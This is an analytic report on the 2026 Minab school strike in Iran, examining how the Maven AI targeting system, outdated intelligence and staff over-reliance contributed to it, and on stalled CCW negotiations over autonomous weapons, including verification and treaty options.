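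Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said AI would probably not have made this mistake. A program that compared satellite images or searched the internet could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. They also said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it already knew about.

Bloomberg's investigation in September, based partly on accounts from people involved in the unpublished inquiry, attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent working on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. *How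 an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the inquiry's findings as a chain of outdated intelligence, wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on every strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

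These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. "AI's role" could mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Possible role of the software | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition mistook the school for a military building | No source reports this; the wrong classification was years old |
| Maven recommended the site on the basis of the wrong record | Bloomberg's sources say so |
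| Staff trusted the recommendation too much | Bloomberg's sources say so, but no figures show how often staff rejected Maven's proposals |
| Faster work left less time to check | Plausible; nobody has published how long the review took |
| Maven failed to warn that the record was out of date | Nobody reports a warning, and engineers added such warnings after the strike |

The mistake began with human error, but that does not explain why nobody noticed it before the missile was launched. A recommendation from a system with more than 179 data sources can appear to be supported by all of them when it may rest on a single old entry. An analyst who sees the same site in a database, on a map and in a ranked list may mistake these for three independent confirmations. This would be automation bias, even though the software had accurately reproduced a human error.

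Albergotti's sources were right that software could have found the school. But the military used such software in the campaign, and the school remained a target. AI's capabilities matter less here than which checks Central Command had set it to perform.

The public evidence does not show whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, and planners could well have put an IRGC naval base on a first-day list drawn up by hand. But CSIS says Maven allowed ten times as many strikes in a day as before. If planners had had room for only 100 targets, they might have left the compound off the list or given it more attention.

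All the witnesses have a stake in who or what is blamed. In March, blaming analysts protected a system the Pentagon was about to make permanent. Central Command staff may now prefer to blame the software or the cuts. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight because they took part in the inquiry and spoke after it had gathered evidence. Still, the accounts are anonymous, and only the full findings could show how much importance investigators gave each failure.

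### The inquiry that nobody has published

Within a month of the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and described what happened. It has taken far longer over Minab. On 7 March Trump said, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. Within days the military opened a formal investigation. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures going back years.

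On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). He has also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the closest the military has come to an admission. That summer Trump said that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he did not think the United States was responsible. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026)). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also told the Associated Press that he expected a full report.

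On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The elections took place on 3 November, and by early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published anything.

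A military may have good reasons to withhold parts of such a report, since they could reveal how the United States collects intelligence. Those reasons do not apply to basic facts, such as who fired the missiles and whether anyone vetted the target, and an election is not a security reason for withholding any of it.

The delay also affects Maven's other users, who include NATO allies. CSIS estimates that the system had about 80,000 users in 2026. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon has since requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for 2027. Allies and members of Congress have had to judge this expansion without the official findings on the system's worst known failure.

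### War crimes and feasible precautions

On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out two February strikes, one on the school and one on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). The mission found that two cruise missiles had hit the school. It described the crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

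"Reasonable grounds" is a standard for opening an investigation, well below the proof a criminal court needs. The mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Airwars gives the same figures, so the two may rely on the same list and should not count as independent confirmation.

A conviction would probably depend on what the attackers knew. Lawyers commonly treat recklessness, but not ordinary carelessness, as enough to make an attack on civilians wilful. If commanders honestly believed that the building belonged to the IRGC, a prosecutor would have to show that someone had ignored an obvious risk. The reported facts instead suggest many smaller failures over seven years, by people who mostly did not know what the others had done. For example, an analyst recorded the change in the wrong tool, which was not a war crime.

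The duty to take precautions fits the strike better. Customary law obliges the United States to do everything feasible to verify a target. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organisation of judges and lawyers, told the UN Human Rights Council that failing to take precautions is itself prohibited, as are direct attacks on civilian objects. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the council that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions at Minab. Amnesty International (2026) argues that if journalists could quickly establish that the school had been separate from the base since at least 2016, a military with far better intelligence could have done so before the attack.

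The argument is persuasive, and three facts about this strike strengthen it. The target was a fixed building. The United States chose when the war would begin, so no enemy forced it to decide within minutes. Its own intelligence services had already identified the school. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a site with recent imagery and public maps, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people.

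The best defence is that planners had limited staff and thousands of sites to consider, and that a single record looks easy to check in hindsight. Feasibility depends on the means available, but a government that reduced those means itself shortly before starting a war has a weaker excuse.

Hegseth also alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school used this way can become a lawful target, although attackers must still weigh the expected civilian deaths. The planners of the Minab strike thought the school was a naval building, and no account of the inquiry suggests that they thought they were attacking a school in military use.

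### What has changed in Maven

At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this warning because, by every published account, the people who approved it lacked the one piece of information that would have given them a reason to refuse.

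Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence, such as public information about activity near a target, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

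| Failure | Reported change | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers accepted an old record | Maven flags inconsistencies; staff refresh planned targets | A flag is useful only if someone has time to follow it up |
| Planners missed public signs of a school | More open-source intelligence | Public data can be wrong, and an enemy can falsify it |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | None known | Analysts may still record warnings where planners cannot see them |
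| The official database was wrong | None known; Maven cannot correct it by itself | The replacement is years late |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | More warnings from Maven | Staff may take the absence of a warning as approval |
| No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site | A handful of refilled posts | Most of the former team has gone |
| Work on the no-strike list stopped | None known | The list may be even older now |

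The new warnings address the most immediate failure, and this is a good use of AI. The software can be oversensitive, because a reviewer needs only minutes to check a false alarm, and missing a school gets people killed. Suppose that 1 per cent of 13,000 proposed targets were civilian sites, and that the check caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. Reviewers would have a manageable 760 or so flagged sites to examine, of which 117 would be civilian, but another 13 civilian sites would pass without a warning.

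Those 13 might be in more danger than before, because a reviewer who knows that Maven checks for schools may look less carefully at a site it has not flagged. The command would therefore also need people to examine a random sample of the unflagged targets. A flag should not remove a target automatically either, because an enemy could then protect a missile depot by registering it online as a kindergarten.

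Maven cannot change the official database. This is partly a safeguard, since software that could change the record on its own might also erase a correct entry. But it means somebody has to enter the correction by hand, and nobody did so after 2019. A warning that stays inside Maven could be lost as the analyst's note was, especially if other commands or services take their targets directly from the database.

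The Pentagon could test the new version on several hundred buildings outside Minab whose use has changed, mixed in with real military sites, and count how many of the buildings Maven flags and how many the reviewers then remove. This would also give a first estimate of how many other entries in the database are as old as the one for Minab. Testing the new version on the Minab record as it stood on 27 February would prove little, because the engineers designed the changes with that case in mind.

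## 2013 to 2026: negotiating international rules

Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons since 2013, though a treaty on these weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people approved the target. They have not agreed on any binding rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

### How the CCW works

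Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is only a framework, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Its rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties adopted the latest protocol in 2003.

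The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a text even if the other 127 parties approve it. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that objects could let the others negotiate one and then decline to join. The veto also allows that state to stop the others from making the rule in that forum.

Consensus is useful because a rule on weapons does more good if the states with the most weapons accept it. In 1995, states agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban, although few armies had badly wanted these weapons.

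### From the first meetings to a draft

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles from this group. The principles state that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should assess the risks and review new weapons. They are not binding, and they refer to "human-machine interaction", although many states had wanted them to require human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an undated article that probably describes the 2019 talks, reports that Russia and the United States objected to references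 to human control in a session that lasted until 3 a.m.

The Sixth Review Conference, in 2021, could agree only on ten more days of meetings the following year, according to *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same text.

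In den Bosch revised that text after each session. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that supported using it as the basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Most of the increase came in one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will.

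### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most supporters of new rules want states to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and to restrict all others so that people keep enough control over them.

The ban adds little if it covers only weapons that the law of war already forbids, such as those that cannot be aimed at a military target. The ICRC (2026) therefore wants the ban to cover any autonomous weapon that targets people. It has also long called for a ban on systems whose effects users cannot predict well enough. The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons through limits set before launch.

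Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the draft of early 2026 required "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that weapons which select and attack targets by themselves comply with the law of war. The wording combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", which most other states prefer. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive, because each army decides what its context requires.

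After the group adopted its final report, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A state can hold that view and still join the consensus, so this wording may not oblige anyone to do anything new.

### What the September report left out

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains the promised elements. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls them "a significant diplomatic breakthrough".

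The text had become weaker in its last hours. The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that American and Russian diplomats rewrote it during the final 15 hours, in a closed meeting with the cameras off. Each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations. According to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, which summarises the report, they removed:

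- a requirement that forces operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way;
- provisions on ethical considerations;
- a requirement that a person review targets selected by AI before an attack.

The first deletion matters most because reliability is easier to test than judgment or control, and the Pentagon has promised it in its own principles since 2020. The third clause is harder to assess from a summary. If it required a person to review every target, it would have come close to a total ban on autonomous weapons, and the opposition to it is not surprising.

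The Post also noted that the deleted clauses resemble the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The United States was therefore opposing internationally much of what it already required of its own military. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, and President Trump had ordered it to do so by September. An international text would be harder to change. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper.

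Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report understated the progress but was still enough to start negotiations.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of bargaining that Løvold describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold supports a treaty, and part of the article relies on what delegates said in the corridors, but it sets out a specific sequence of drafts. Løvold's earlier articles, including *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), describe the two October proposals.

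| Date in 2026 | Proposed task | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-October, seven states | Negotiate a protocol in 25 days of talks, with a draft in 2027 | |
| 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru | Negotiate a protocol in 15 days of talks a year, with a draft by 2028 | One more year |
| 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | All the operative parts are in square brackets, meaning that states have not agreed on them |
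| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| 21 November, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| 21 November, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions mentioned |

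A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority kept making concessions until Russia stopped objecting.

The final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the group will draft provisions and recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that the parties will decide only after the drafting is finished. Any party can therefore block the text, and later its adoption as a protocol.

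Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the result "a significant step forward". In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry said that states had agreed to start drafting an instrument to regulate the use of autonomous weapons. It added that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

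The Swiss claim is partly right, since under the 2023 mandate the experts had to formulate elements of an instrument, and they now have to write the instrument itself. But the result is poor compared with what most states wanted. Like the old mandate, the new one leaves the legal nature of the outcome open, so the parties have made no progress on the most important question since 2023. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

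### Who wants what

Russia argues that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. It also insists that decisions be made by consensus, which preserves its ability to block them.

The United States prefers voluntary norms, and for years it has argued that existing law is adequate and that better technology may reduce civilian harm. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that Washington favours voluntary guidelines whenever it wants to preserve a technological lead, and has done the same on cyber and space weapons. That motive explains the US position better than a general dislike of rules, since the Pentagon writes many rules of its own.

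Israel has also argued that the law of war is sufficient, and voted against negotiations at the UN in October. Opposition extends beyond the states that vote no. Turkey, for example, says the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

China's position is more ambiguous. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that almost nothing would qualify. The weapon would have to be lethal, involve no human at any stage, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so China can support this ban without giving up any system it is likely to build.

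Ukraine refuses to limit its military AI unless Russia limits its own, but in its 2024 White Paper it called for international rules with an effective way to check compliance. The Geneva talks have not produced such a way to check. Ukraine's support for international rules is therefore conditional, and it would probably want Russia to be bound by the same rules.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on a protocol. Supporters of a treaty say states wrote the law of war for decisions made by people, not for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC also wants binding rules, to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

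### The General Assembly and the summits

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia against. A second resolution, a year later, led to consultations in New York that included states outside the CCW.

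On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution left the instrument's legal force open, so the vote does not measure how many states would sign a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states is a better guide, although it includes some that were merely open to the idea.

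The Assembly has also discussed military AI other than autonomous weapons. In a December 2024 resolution, it asked for views on the subject, and the ICRC's April 2025 submission was one of the replies. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on the subject. In October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute announced another forum, which will work on voluntary guidelines for companies, a shared vocabulary and misuse by armed groups, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

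The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. None of the resulting documents is binding.

| Summit | Document | Endorsed | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not endorse; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
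| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration on putting principles into practice | 35 of 85 states present, including Ukraine, Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first summit, but at the third it would not endorse even a voluntary text. That makes it harder to accept that it objects only to binding law in Geneva. Endorsements fell from about 60 to 35, which suggests that voluntary commitments do not automatically attract more states over time.

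Small agreements between rivals may be easier to reach. In September 2026 the United States proposed a system through which it and China could warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not limit any weapon.

### Why decision support is mostly outside the talks

The CCW deals with weapons, and the September report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Lavender and Maven do not fit this description as long as a person approves the attack. The report does not specify what counts as intervention, so a state could argue that a single click is enough.

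That creates a bad incentive, because an army could avoid strict limits on autonomous weapons by adding a person who approves everything on the screen.

The boundary is less clear for networks. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which EJIL: Talk! interprets as those a weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, because the battery can fire without it. The September report instead refers to weapons and components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, a separate program may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack. The combination may change from one strike to the next.

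Read literally, the new phrase could include targeting software connected to an autonomous weapon, even if people normally use that software for other purposes. States would then have to review the software as part of a weapon. Negotiators may not have intended this, since the chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Even the literal reading would not cover software that only advises people.

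Governments also have practical reasons to leave decision support out. Far more of them use it, it does many harmless jobs, and a definition broad enough to include Maven might also include an ordinary digital map. A rule could avoid that problem by regulating the task instead of the software. For example, it could legally require users to check the software's output against other intelligence, as the ICRC recommends. Such a requirement would fit better in a general text on targeting than in a weapons protocol.

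### Does existing law suffice?

Russia and the United States are right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. A new treaty that merely repeated the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions would add nothing.

The existing rules do not specify how reliable a weapon must be, how long it may search for targets on its own or what it must do after losing contact with its operator. Each army decides this for itself, usually in secret. States have filled similar gaps before. The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when the CCW banned blinding lasers, but the specific ban left less room for argument about whether permanent blindness was excessive.

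A specific rule for autonomous weapons would be most useful where commanders now have to guess. "Do not release a weapon that targets people" is easier to follow than a duty to do whatever is feasible. But it would also forbid some attacks that might be lawful today, such as one on a trench holding only soldiers who are fighting. Supporters have to defend that restriction openly, because it is the main drawback of a clear rule.

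### Would rivals cheat?

They might. Both sides in Ukraine have reportedly tested drones that select their own targets, and neither would trust the other's promise to stop.

How much a law-abiding state would lose depends on what the treaty permits. Under the two-part approach, Ukraine could keep terminal guidance for targets that a pilot has chosen, as well as interceptors that attack uncrewed drones. It would give up drones that hunt for people by themselves. These weapons are still unproven, but they would matter more if jamming regularly cut the pilot's link to the drone before the pilot saw any target.

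Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they fear Russia. A ban on useful weapons is therefore weakest along the borders where fighting is most likely. But most parties have stayed in the treaty even though Russia never joined, so a treaty can last without including every rival.

### Can anyone verify a limit on software?

Verifying compliance is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which an army can change in minutes. Armies would also resist showing their code to inspectors, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises targets could learn to deceive it.

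Random inspections could in principle detect banned software. If 1 per cent of a large stock of drones carried it, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But an army could change the software before the inspectors arrived or after they left, and during a war it would be very unlikely to let them in.

A more realistic method is to keep evidence for later. Before using a version of its software, an army could deposit a *cryptographic hash* of it with a neutral body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, but does not reveal the file's contents. After a disputed attack, the army would show investigators the software, and they could check that its hash matched the deposited one. A match would prove that nobody had altered the file, but not that the drone had been running it. To prove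 that, investigators would need a log from the drone or the drone's own computer.

Wreckage can also provide evidence without the owner's cooperation, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. Even if the drone's code had been encrypted, its missing antennas would still have been visible. Some limits would not leave such physical traces.

| Limit | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- |
| No weapons that target people | Wreckage, victims and sometimes the code; one violation may look like an accident, but a pattern would be harder to explain |
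| Limits on area and duration | Flight logs, if the owner provides them |
| A minimum level of reliability | Test results, if the owner publishes them or allows independent tests |
| Appropriate human judgment | Very little without records and witnesses from inside the army |

When compliance with a treaty is hard to verify, countries have a strong reason not to rely on it for advance warning of a surprise attack, as they do with limits on nuclear missiles. This is a weaker reason to have no rule, because armies also don't let inspectors check compliance with most of the law of war during a battle. Investigators work afterwards with evidence from victims, fragments and testimony, and their findings can support trials, sanctions and changes in training.

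### A treaty outside the CCW

Before the conference, Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW's ability to deal with modern threats. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to make rules elsewhere.

The usual model is the ban on landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel ones. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did. Most countries stopped producing and trading the mines, and armies outside the treaty also came under pressure not to use them.

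States could also adopt a treaty through the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and the September elements would provide a starting text.

An outside treaty could contain stronger rules, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because its supporters would not have to remove wording that Russia opposed. States that are now only "open" to a treaty would also have to decide whether to join.

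Its main weakness is that most of the states known to use or test these systems might stay out. Supply is also harder to restrict than it was for mines, because AI drones can run on cheap commercial computers that civilian industry also needs. Public disapproval may be weaker too, since people can recognise an injury from a mine but usually cannot see whether software chose the target. In an October 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. However, the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and agreeing with a general aim is easier than accepting a military disadvantage.

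For now, supporters could take part in the CCW talks while preparing a separate text, and set a date in 2028 after which they would negotiate without the objectors. This would also give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain, because a veto gives them less power if the majority can negotiate elsewhere. However, a separate process could divide diplomats' time, and smaller delegations already struggled to keep up in September.
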